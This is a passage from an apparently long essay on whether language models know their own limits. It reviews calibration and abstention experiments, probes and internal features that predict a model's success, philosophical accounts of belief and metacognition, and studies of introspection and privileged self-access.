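where u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars. Suppose the cut-off is 80% when the model has won and lost nothing, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then u(−1) = −4, which means that the model chooses as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as winning one is good. Every model in the experiment acted as if it preferred more money to less and disliked risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the choices were roughly rational given the estimates, and that the models did badly because the estimates were too high.

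This would explain how a small change in Sonnet 3.5's estimates could change so many of its decisions. In a hypothetical example, if most of its estimates were 85% and its cut-off was 80%, a six-point drop would turn most of its acceptances into refusals.

However, a risk-neutral model that overstates its confidence could make the same choices. Suppose the model always states a figure halfway between 100% and the estimate it acts on. If it accepts every contract for which its working estimate is above 50%, it will have a sharp cut-off at a stated 75%. It will look risk-averse, though its working estimates might be perfectly calibrated.

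Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its decisions, but they take the close fit between stated confidence and decisions as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. The fit shows only that the estimates and the decisions rank contracts in the same order, which would still be true if a model consistently exaggerated its confidence. Some agreement is also unsurprising because each model had to output its estimate just before its decision, in the same reply, so the estimate was part of the text from which it produced the decision.

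On the dispositional reading, we can say that Sonnet 3.5 came closer to acting within its limits without settling which explanation is right. But the payoffs never changed, so the experiment does not show whether the model would have been more cautious if failure had cost nine dollars, or bolder if failure had cost ten cents.

### Carrying on with a task that is going badly

A system that acts within its limits should also stop or ask for help when a task it has started is going badly. Barkan and colleagues' third experiment bears on this indirectly. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 repairs to real software, with up to 70 tool calls (commands that the model runs on a computer) for each repair. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. The models gained nothing by giving up, so the experiment measured the estimates they might use to decide whether to stop, not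 whether they would stop.

Most of the estimates did not improve as the models became familiar with each repair, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first they discriminated better between repairs they would complete and repairs they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the ones they would complete. But their confidence also rose slowly on the others, and in the later steps they discriminated worse than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. Four models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call.

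Because this kind of repair requires running commands, the researchers let some of the models reason before replying. Those models estimated their chances of success no better than the others did. A model whose confidence rises with every step, regardless of how the work is going, has little reason to stop and ask for help.

### Passing a question to a teammate

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, trying to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt includes a record of how the teammate did on earlier questions. Suppose the model can answer half of the questions, and the teammate has a 60% chance of getting any question right. If the model passed on every question, the team would score 60%. If it answered every question it could and passed on the rest, the team would score 50% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%.

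Ackerman used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He first tested which questions each model got right on its own. Then he measured how closely its decisions in the game matched those results, controlling for surface features of the questions such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. The result is a partial correlation, which is 0 if the decisions contain no information about the model's success beyond those features and 1 if the match is perfect. Many models scored significantly above 0, and newer ones tended to score higher, but none scored above 0.3 on any set of questions.

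This measure may understate the information the models had available. A model can be unsure of an answer that turns out to be right, so Ackerman also compared the decisions with how evenly each model had spread its probability over the multiple-choice options when it answered alone. By this second measure, the best model's partial correlation was nearly 0.5. Context also affected the results, since models that chose to answer in the game gave a different answer from their original one almost 30% of the time.

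Surface features often predicted the decisions at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did, and sometimes they misled the models. Several models passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever lifted its team above the score of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. The same version learned to decline contracts, which is some evidence of a disposition not tied to one prompt or kind of task.

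### Guessing when the answer is wrong

More recent figures come from a benchmark that lets models decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and software. There are 3,000 of them, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

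At the end of October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported how often models gave a wrong answer when they failed to give the right one. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guessed more than the model it replaced, despite being more capable overall.

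A low rate does not prove that a model knows its limits, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, and it counts questions that a model declined but could have answered. The firm's net score partly addresses this problem by adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, the same payoffs as in Barkan and colleagues' contracts. We can use the published scores to estimate how each model did per 100 questions, and what it would have scored if each wrong answer had lost five points.

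| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 50 | 46 | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 37 | 54 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.3 | 17 | 48 | −21 |

Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers, but Carbon had the best score at the lower penalty, and Argon would have had the best score at the higher one. The last column assumes that the models would have answered the same way whatever the penalty. A system that knew its limits would have declined more questions as the penalty rose, so the best test would be to repeat the benchmark with different penalties and tell the models the penalty each time.

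### Dislike of risk and training to please

A model's choices depend on more than its chance of success. It may decline a task because it is averse to risk, or attempt one because raters preferred helpful-looking answers during its training. In Ackerman's game, the OpenAI models were almost always biased towards answering questions themselves, and some models seldom passed a question to a teammate, even one who had never been wrong. Barkan and colleagues told models to decline contracts they were not confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Sonnet 3.5 may simply have followed these instructions better than GPT-4.1 did.

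Training can reward guessing. If developers score a model only by its number of right answers, an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". A model trained this way could contain accurate information about its limits and still guess at everything.

These influences can explain how many tasks a model accepts, but not, by themselves, which ones. A model that is merely cautious or obliging will accept solvable and unsolvable contracts at the same rate, so a and b will be equal and its profit will be zero. To follow an instruction to decline when unsure, a model also needs some information about when to be unsure. Profits above zero are therefore evidence that something in the model tracks whether it will succeed.

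To measure how closely a model's choices track its abilities, researchers could have it choose which of two tasks to do. It has to do one of them, so a general eagerness to help would not favour either. Among pairs where the model can do only one of the tasks, the percentage in which it picks that task is a version of AUROC based on choices instead of statements.

Economists have a method that could show whether a model thinks its chance of succeeding at a task is 60% or 90%, which comparing two tasks would not. They offer a choice between a dollar for succeeding at the task and a lottery ticket that pays a dollar with a known probability, then vary that probability. If the model prefers the task to a 50% ticket but prefers a 60% ticket to the task, it acts as if its chance is between 50% and 60%. Its attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice, because both options pay either a dollar or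 nothing. Eagerness to help could still make it choose the task too often, but researchers could estimate this bias with tasks on which its chance is already known, such as calling a coin toss.

### Tasks that look difficult

A model could also do well by declining whatever looks difficult, without any information about itself. Barkan and colleagues' contracts cannot rule this out, because they involved only tasks that every model solved or every model failed. The same choices would therefore have been right for every model. If Sonnet 3.5 had copied the decisions of a perfectly informed GPT-4.1, it would have earned the full 50 cents per offer.

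One might reply that it does not matter if a model judges tasks only by how hard they look. A climber who judges trees by the height of their branches still acts within her limits if she climbs only the trees she can. Such a policy needs a cut-off, which must be lower for a weak system than for a strong one. A cut-off that matches the model's abilities carries information about the model, even if the rest of the policy doesn't.

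This reply works when tasks are as difficult for the system as they look to it. But the websocket task looked equally easy to Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2, and only one of them could do it. For tasks like this, no cut-off on apparent difficulty will separate what a model can do from what it can't.

Researchers could test whether a model's choices depend on something specific to it by using tasks that only one of two models can do. Suppose model A can do 50 tasks that model B can't, and B can do 50 that A can't. Both models are offered all 100 as contracts, and a model earns a dollar for each accepted task it completes and loses a dollar for each one it fails. If they follow the same policy, they will accept the same tasks, say x of those that A can do and y of those that B can do. A then earns x − y and B earns y − x, so their combined profit is zero, whatever that policy is. A combined profit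 above zero would show that at least one model's choices depend on something specific to it.

Ackerman's statistical controls serve the same purpose less directly. A small correlation remains after he controls for the surface features he measured, although he accepts that there may be other cues he did not measure. Developers may also have trained some models on information about the kinds of question they are good or bad at. On the dispositional reading, a model that uses such information to choose its tasks knows something about its limits.

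Another test is to change the model's abilities while keeping the tasks the same. Researchers could remove a tool, or fine-tune the model to be worse at one kind of problem, and then see whether it starts to decline the tasks it can no longer do. A policy that tracks only how hard a task looks would make the same choices as before. If the definition requires choices to follow real abilities, it has to cover cases like this.

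### Whether the disposition is already a belief

The dispositional reading may not differ from the view that knowing what one can do is having a true, well-founded belief about it, because some philosophers think that believing something just is having certain dispositions. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle describes someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. She tends to skate warily, warn other people, imagine accidents and say that the ice is thin if anyone asks. For Ryle, the belief consists in tendencies like these, not in a further inner state that causes them. If he is right, a model believes that it cannot do certain tasks if it declines them and also does everything else we would expect of something with that belief.

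Robert Stalnaker's version, in *Inquiry* (1984), gives less weight to speech. On his view, to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and all one's others were true. By this standard, Sonnet 3.5's refusals are better evidence of what it believes than its stated percentages, but they are evidence only if we know what it wants. A model that declines a contract may have a low estimate of its chances, or a high estimate and a strong dislike of losing. Critics of dispositional theories have long objected that people's beliefs, too, imply no particular behaviour until we specify their desires. The choice between a task and a lottery ticket would help, because both options offer the same prizes.

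In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel holds that each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions we expect of anyone with that belief. These include ways of acting and speaking, the conclusions a person would draw, and feelings such as surprise at learning she was wrong. Someone who fits only part of the stereotype may be in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel later gave the example of Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is reliably more surprised when a black student says something clever. He thinks we should describe how Juliet is disposed to speak and react rather than insist on a yes or no answer about what she believes.

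Sonnet 3.5 resembles Juliet. It declined about half of the contracts, as one would expect if it believed it would fail many of them, but it kept stating high chances of success. On Ryle's or Schwitzgebel's account, that belief includes both choosing cautiously and stating low chances of success, and Sonnet 3.5 did only the first. It is also an open question whether a network can have any of the feelings in Schwitzgebel's stereotype.

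If these theories are correct, believing that one has a limit differs from being disposed to act on it only in how wide a range of behavior is involved. A model that declines difficult contracts in one format has a narrow disposition. Suppose it also schedules extra time for such tasks when it plans a project, recommends another model for them, gives low estimates of its chances when asked, and changes all of this after fine-tuning improves its abilities. Ryle and Stalnaker would then have little reason to deny that it believed it had those limits. The belief would count as knowledge only if it were not accurate by luck, and the best evidence against luck is the change in behavior after fine-tuning.

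Philosophers who think beliefs are internal representations would reject this. On their view, a person paralysed by an injury can keep all her beliefs about the ice even though she can no longer skate or warn anyone, and a machine could produce the right behaviour from a vast table of responses without believing anything. They would treat a model's choices as at most evidence of a belief, and would want to know what inside the network produces them.

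## Internal signals of likely success

Someone who cannot remember the capital of Australia may still feel sure that she would recognise it in a list. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. She can have it without inferring it from beliefs about her memory, and before she makes any choice. The philosopher Joëlle Proust regards it as an example of procedural metacognition, in which people monitor and control their own mental performance without a belief about it. A network could similarly contain a state that tracks its chances of success but is neither a belief about its abilities nor a tendency to choose certain tasks.

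### Feelings of knowing

In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), Proust argues that metacognitive feelings, such as the feeling of knowing, evaluate mental actions like searching one's memory. A strong feeling of knowing leads a person to keep searching, and a weak one leads her to give up. Having the feeling doesn't require a concept of memory or knowledge, so Proust thinks that some animals can have it too.

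The psychologist Asher Koriat found that such feelings come from what a person retrieves while searching for the answer, not from inspecting the missing answer itself. In experiments published in 1993, people memorised short strings of letters and later tried to recall them. The more letters came to mind, the surer they felt that they would recognise the string, even if the letters were wrong. The feeling was still a fairly good guide, because most of the letters that came to mind were right. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) attributes these feelings to cues that include the amount, accessibility and vividness of what a person retrieves.

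Familiarity is another cue. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) had people practise arithmetic problems, then showed them a problem and gave them less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer or work it out. When a new problem combined familiar numbers with a different operation, people often chose to recall an answer they had never learned. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites later work by Koriat to make the same point, that people who seem to be looking into their own memory may be relying on familiarity.

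### An uncertain dolphin

In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip to an easier trial. The dolphin mostly pressed the third paddle when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it found the two kinds of tone hard to tell apart. Smith saw this as evidence that the dolphin was monitoring its own uncertainty.

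The philosopher Peter Carruthers replied in 2008 that the dolphin need not represent its own mind. Suppose it hears a tone that seems slightly more likely to be low than high. A right answer brings a fish and a wrong one brings a long wait, so the third paddle is more attractive than either of the first two. To choose it, the dolphin only needs to represent tones, fish and waiting. Robert Hampton's experiments with monkeys are harder to explain this way, because the monkeys had to decide whether to take a memory test before they saw its options. But a critic can say that a faint memory of the picture led them to decline, even though they didn't represent it as a memory.

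Proust's position lies between these two. She accepts that the animals don't represent their own minds as such, but thinks that they monitor their own performance. Singh and colleagues note that progress on this question eventually required evidence from brains as well as behaviour. In 2008, for example, Adam Kepecs and his colleagues found neurons in rats whose firing varied with how uncertain a choice between two smells was. Researchers can look inside a network far more easily than inside a rat, but their findings are open to the same dispute.

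### Building a probe for success

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for such a signal in six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They saved each model's activations at the last token of a question, such as which country the city of Hungerford is in, before it output anything. Their probes score a question by how far its activations lie along a direction, w, which runs from the average for trivia questions the model got wrong to the average for those it got right. If h is the list of activations for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages, the score is

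(h − μ)·w / |w|

Suppose h contained only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for right answers and (0, −2) for wrong ones. Then w is (4, 3), its length |w| is 5, and μ is (2, −0.5). A question with activations (5, 1) scores (3 × 4 + 1.5 × 3)/5 = 3.3, and one with activations (1, −2) scores −1.7. The probe therefore ranks the first question as more likely to succeed. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

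The researchers used a separate set of 10,000 trivia questions to find the best layer for each model. Early layers did poorly, and the best one was usually between the middle and the end of the network. The probes did as well when trained on 2,560 questions as on the full training set of more than 48,000.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probes with two alternatives. One was to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. The other was a program trained on the model's past results to predict which questions the model would get right, using a numerical summary of each question made by a different network. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

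| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Model's stated confidence | Program that sees only the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
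| Arithmetic word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the outside program did about as well as the probes, so that result alone is no evidence that the activations contain anything special. The probes did better on new subjects, where the program's accuracy fell much further. They also usually beat the models' stated confidence, but on simple arithmetic the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.91 and the probe scored 0.84.

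The trivia probes performed close to chance on word problems. A probe can fail on new material for superficial reasons, so this does not show that the activations lacked the information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes that read an injected signal from networks with random weights were right 21% to 29% of the time on new text with numbered sentences, but only 11% to 12% of the time without the numbering. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained probes on word problems, and these did better on word problems than the trivia probes had. The activations may therefore carry information about success in both areas, but in different directions.

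Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a program that used only the words in the problem. But for a general model of the same size, the length of the problem was a better predictor than the linear probe (0.73 compared with 0.68).

More reasoning made success harder to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of problems it solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still there but a linear probe could not read it. A model may also contain less information about the outcome before it reasons at length, because the outcome depends partly on steps it has not yet taken.

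### Familiar names

Some of the signal may be familiarity. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues examined Mistral 7B's answers about birth years, the correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The answer for A. A. Milne also scored very highly, though it was ten years off. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" scored even lower than questions they answered incorrectly.

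*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found more specific signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a list of activations down into a few components, called features, out of many thousands. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones. The second responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

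They then altered the features while the model answered questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. When they changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model decline slightly less often, and in one example it then invented facts about a nonexistent player. The interventions were large, about twice the usual overall size of the activations, and their effects were weaker in two larger models.

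Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the model's features lead it to decline to answer, and these are active by default. When a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, known-answer features suppress them and the model answers. The model declined to name the sport of "Michael Batkin", an unknown person, but when the researchers activated the known-answer features, it replied that he plays chess.

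The mechanism can also go wrong without anyone interfering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for known names were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. This resembles Reder and Ritter's result, in which familiar numbers led people to try to recall answers they had never learned.

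### When a signal represents something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

An accurate probe is evidence for the first condition only. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the information that one variable carries about another as the reduction in uncertainty it provides:

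I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether it will solve each one. A yes-or-no signal that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits, so it carries 0.28 bits of information about success. A signal that is *wrong* 80% of the time carries just as much, because an observer can reverse it.

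Carrying information is not enough for a state to be able to misrepresent. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms that shift everything she sees to one side. At first she reaches to the left of objects that are on the right, yet her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. We can call those states mistaken only if we consider how she uses them.

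The experiments show that the network uses the information in its familiarity features, but it is less clear what those features represent. The known-name features might represent "I can answer this", in which case the representation was wrong for the Karpathy question. Or they might represent "this name is familiar", which was accurate, and the mistake came later, when the network answered anyway. Their effect on refusals supports the first reading, since they allow the network to answer. But recognising the name was enough to activate them, which supports the second.

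Another feature that Ferrando and colleagues found raises a similar problem. It predicted which questions Gemma 2B IT, a related model, would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. But in ordinary text, it responded to passages such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature may represent that something is unknown without representing who doesn't know it.

Yetman requires that the system be able to exploit the information a state carries, that doing so enable robust behaviour, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour. His conditions do not include misrepresentation, and the behaviour does not have to succeed. Someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost, but she is still using the map. A network could likewise represent its chances of success and use the information badly, for example by writing longer and more confident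 answers when its chances are low.

### Readable by researchers, used by the network

Some information in a network seems to have little effect on what the network does. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option from a model's activations and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. The first picked the correct option more often than the model did, so information about the right answer was available to a probe even though the model chose something else on many questions.

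A signal of likely success could likewise be readable without guiding the model's choices. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not need the networks to use the signal, because they wrote a separate program that reads the probes for several models and sends each problem to the model with the best balance of likely success and cost. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the best model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. The system as a whole acts within its limits in the dispositional sense, even if none of its networks would decline a problem.

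To find out what a network uses a signal for, researchers have to alter it and see what changes.

| Signal | Does it predict success or failure? | Does altering it change whether the model answers? | Does altering it change what the model outputs about its knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Name features in Gemma 2 2B | Yes, for facts about names | Yes | Slightly |
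| Known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Partly; they misfire on some familiar names | Yes | Not tested separately |

The last column matters because a signal that controls whether a model refuses does not necessarily control what it says about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a certain player, film, song or city. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made "yes" less likely for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature made "yes" more likely for unknown names, but the effects were small.

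The unknown-name feature also interferes with the ability it tracks. Some parts of the network copy facts about a name to the place where the model produces its answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature, those parts attended less to the name, even when the model knew it. A signal that only monitored the model's knowledge would change its refusals or reports without affecting its recall.

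Proust might count this link between monitoring and control in the feature's favour, because a feeling of knowing also affects how hard a person searches her memory. Carruthers could reply that a network responding differently to rare names is processing names, not monitoring itself. The experiments support the claim that the network uses familiarity to decide whether to answer, but they do not settle whether it also represents its own ability to answer.

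### How much of the work does the probe do?

A probe can be accurate partly because of what it learns from the researchers' labels. Suppose a model gets 90% of science questions right and 10% of history questions, and the test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that reads only the subject of each question would have an AUROC of 0.90:

(0.9 × 0.9) + ½(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

A probe that relies on the question's topic could not tell which history questions the model will get right. The activations also don't have to encode that the model is bad at history. They only need to indicate that the question is about history, because the probe can learn from the labels that the model does badly on such questions. The knowledge of the model's weakness would then be in the probe, not the network.

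Seo and colleagues found this in real data, where Llama 3 8B's success rate on one set of factual questions was close to 0 or 1 for many subjects. The form of the question can have the same effect, since anyone can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well a predictor would do with information about the question alone, and subtracting that from the predictor's actual performance. They use the difference as an estimate of the model's self-awareness. This assumes that the contributions of question information and self-awareness add up, which is only an approximation.

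Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a more general check. They trained probes on arbitrary labels that the network could not have learned, such as a random category for each word. A probe that does well on this control task must have memorised the labels itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 85% on the real task and 80% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers then cannot tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant patterns.

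*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this check to success probes that predict whether an activation from a model's chain of thought will lead to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the chain led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 of the original probes in the main analysis outperformed these controls, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling labels within each subject could address the history example in the same way.

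Control tasks show whether the activations contain more than a shortcut, but not whether the information concerns the network itself.

### The model's ability or the question's difficulty?

A probe that passes these checks might still be measuring how hard the question is for anyone. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with problems from a school mathematics competition whose difficulty for students was known. They trained one set of probes to predict that difficulty and another to predict each model's own success rate. The probes predicted difficulty for students more accurately, with a rank correlation between prediction and truth of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' success rates.

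The two signals differed, though. The probes for the model's success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' results did, and the two kinds of difficulty diverged further as the model reasoned more. The model also wrote longer chains of thought for problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. But a signal that differs from human difficulty may still reflect what is hard for language models in general.

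*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its success better than another model's activations do. For example, it compared a probe trained to predict Llama's right answers from Llama's activations with one trained to predict the same answers from Gemma's. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detected which questions Gemma answers correctly would also predict Llama's success well.

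The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 0.03 to 0.08 in AUROC at the best layers of the three smaller models they tested. The advantage was absent in early layers and appeared about a third of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether the model is retrieving the fact from memory, which depends on what that model learned in training.

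This is evidence that a model's activations contain information about the model itself, but not much. The published differences imply that the smaller models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions, even at the best layers. A success probe's accuracy on an ordinary test therefore probably comes mostly from information about which questions are hard for models of that kind.

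In mathematics, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's, even where the models disagreed. On one set of school-level problems, the other model's were usually better. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that mathematical difficulty depends mainly on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. That would also explain why a model's activations might signal that it lacks a fact but give no comparable signal that it cannot find a proof. But nearly all of these results come from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger models may contain more information about their own reasoning.

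## Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

In a section of *The Concept of Mind* titled "Self-Knowledge Without Privileged Access", Ryle argued that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. A woman learns that she is impatient by noticing how she behaves in queues, and she could learn the same about her brother by watching him. She has more evidence about herself because she is always there, but it is the same kind of evidence.

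On the opposing view, each of us has a special route to some facts about ourselves. A man can tell that he is thinking about lunch without watching what he does, but his colleague can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that self-knowledge is privileged, and a minority deny it. MIT OpenCourseWare's seminar notes on Ryle list two possible replies. He could say that the difference is smaller than it seems, because people make similar mistakes about their own minds and other people's. Or he could accept the difference and say it arises because we usually have more evidence about ourselves and get some of it more directly.

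This dispute is mostly about thoughts and feelings. An outsider often knows a person's abilities better than the person does. A coach with a stopwatch may know how fast a runner can cover a mile when the runner has no idea. So someone can believe that people have a special way of knowing their own thoughts and still deny that they have one for knowing their own abilities.

Ryle's view of self-knowledge is also separate from his view of know-how. Someone could agree with him that knowing how to swim is an ability, but think that swimmers have a special way of learning that they have it, such as the sense of agency that Vetter describes. Someone could also think that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, but that swimmers learn what they can do only by watching the results, as a coach does. So evidence that models have no special way of learning about themselves would not support Ryle's account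 of know-how. Such models might still know what they can do, in the way a coach knows what a swimmer can do.

### Which outsider does the model have to beat?

Researchers who test models for privileged access compare them with different outsiders. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, use an equally informed model. By their definition, a model M1 learns a fact by introspection if

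1. M1 reports the fact correctly when someone asks, and
2. a stronger model M2, which has M1's training data, does not report it in answer to the same question.

In one of their examples, a model correctly outputs "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If its training data contained many corrections of its multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, so the report is probably not introspective. If the data contained no such feedback, the report could be introspective.

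Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also take computation into account. They say introspection requires a process that gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use without more computation. They were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), which requires only that a model describe an internal state accurately and that the state help to cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues think this is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

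*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having "strict privileged access" to a quantity if the model can recover it because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so.

Suppose a model correctly reports that it would solve a programming task in 30% of attempts. The table shows when this report would be evidence of privileged access under each definition.

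| Definition | What the outsider can use | When the report would count |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues' | The model's training data or, in their experiments, examples of its behaviour | A stronger model with the same data does not give the right figure |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues' | Any method that costs no more than the report | No equally cheap method is as reliable |
| Aoki and colleagues' | The model's input and output texts | The texts do not reveal the figure, as they would if they included many attempts at the task |

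An outsider can find out how a model would answer a question with a short answer by running the model on it, which takes about as much computation as having the model predict its answer. Read literally, the definition's limit on computation would exclude most self-prediction of this kind, although Song, Lederman and colleagues themselves cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access. A success rate is different because an outsider needs many full attempts to measure it. A model that could report its success rate in one word would save a lot of computation, but for the model to have privileged access, its report would still have to be more accurate than other estimates that take little computation, such as a guess based on how hard the task looks.

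### Predicting the second letter of an answer

Binder and colleagues asked models about answers the models had not yet given. For example, they might tell a model to suppose that someone had asked it to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", and then ask for the second character of its response. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They also asked whether a model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning first.

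At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on other sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement could have come entirely from patterns in the training examples. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first model's behavior.

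| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result is not just due to one model being better at prediction. In a separate analysis, more data did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

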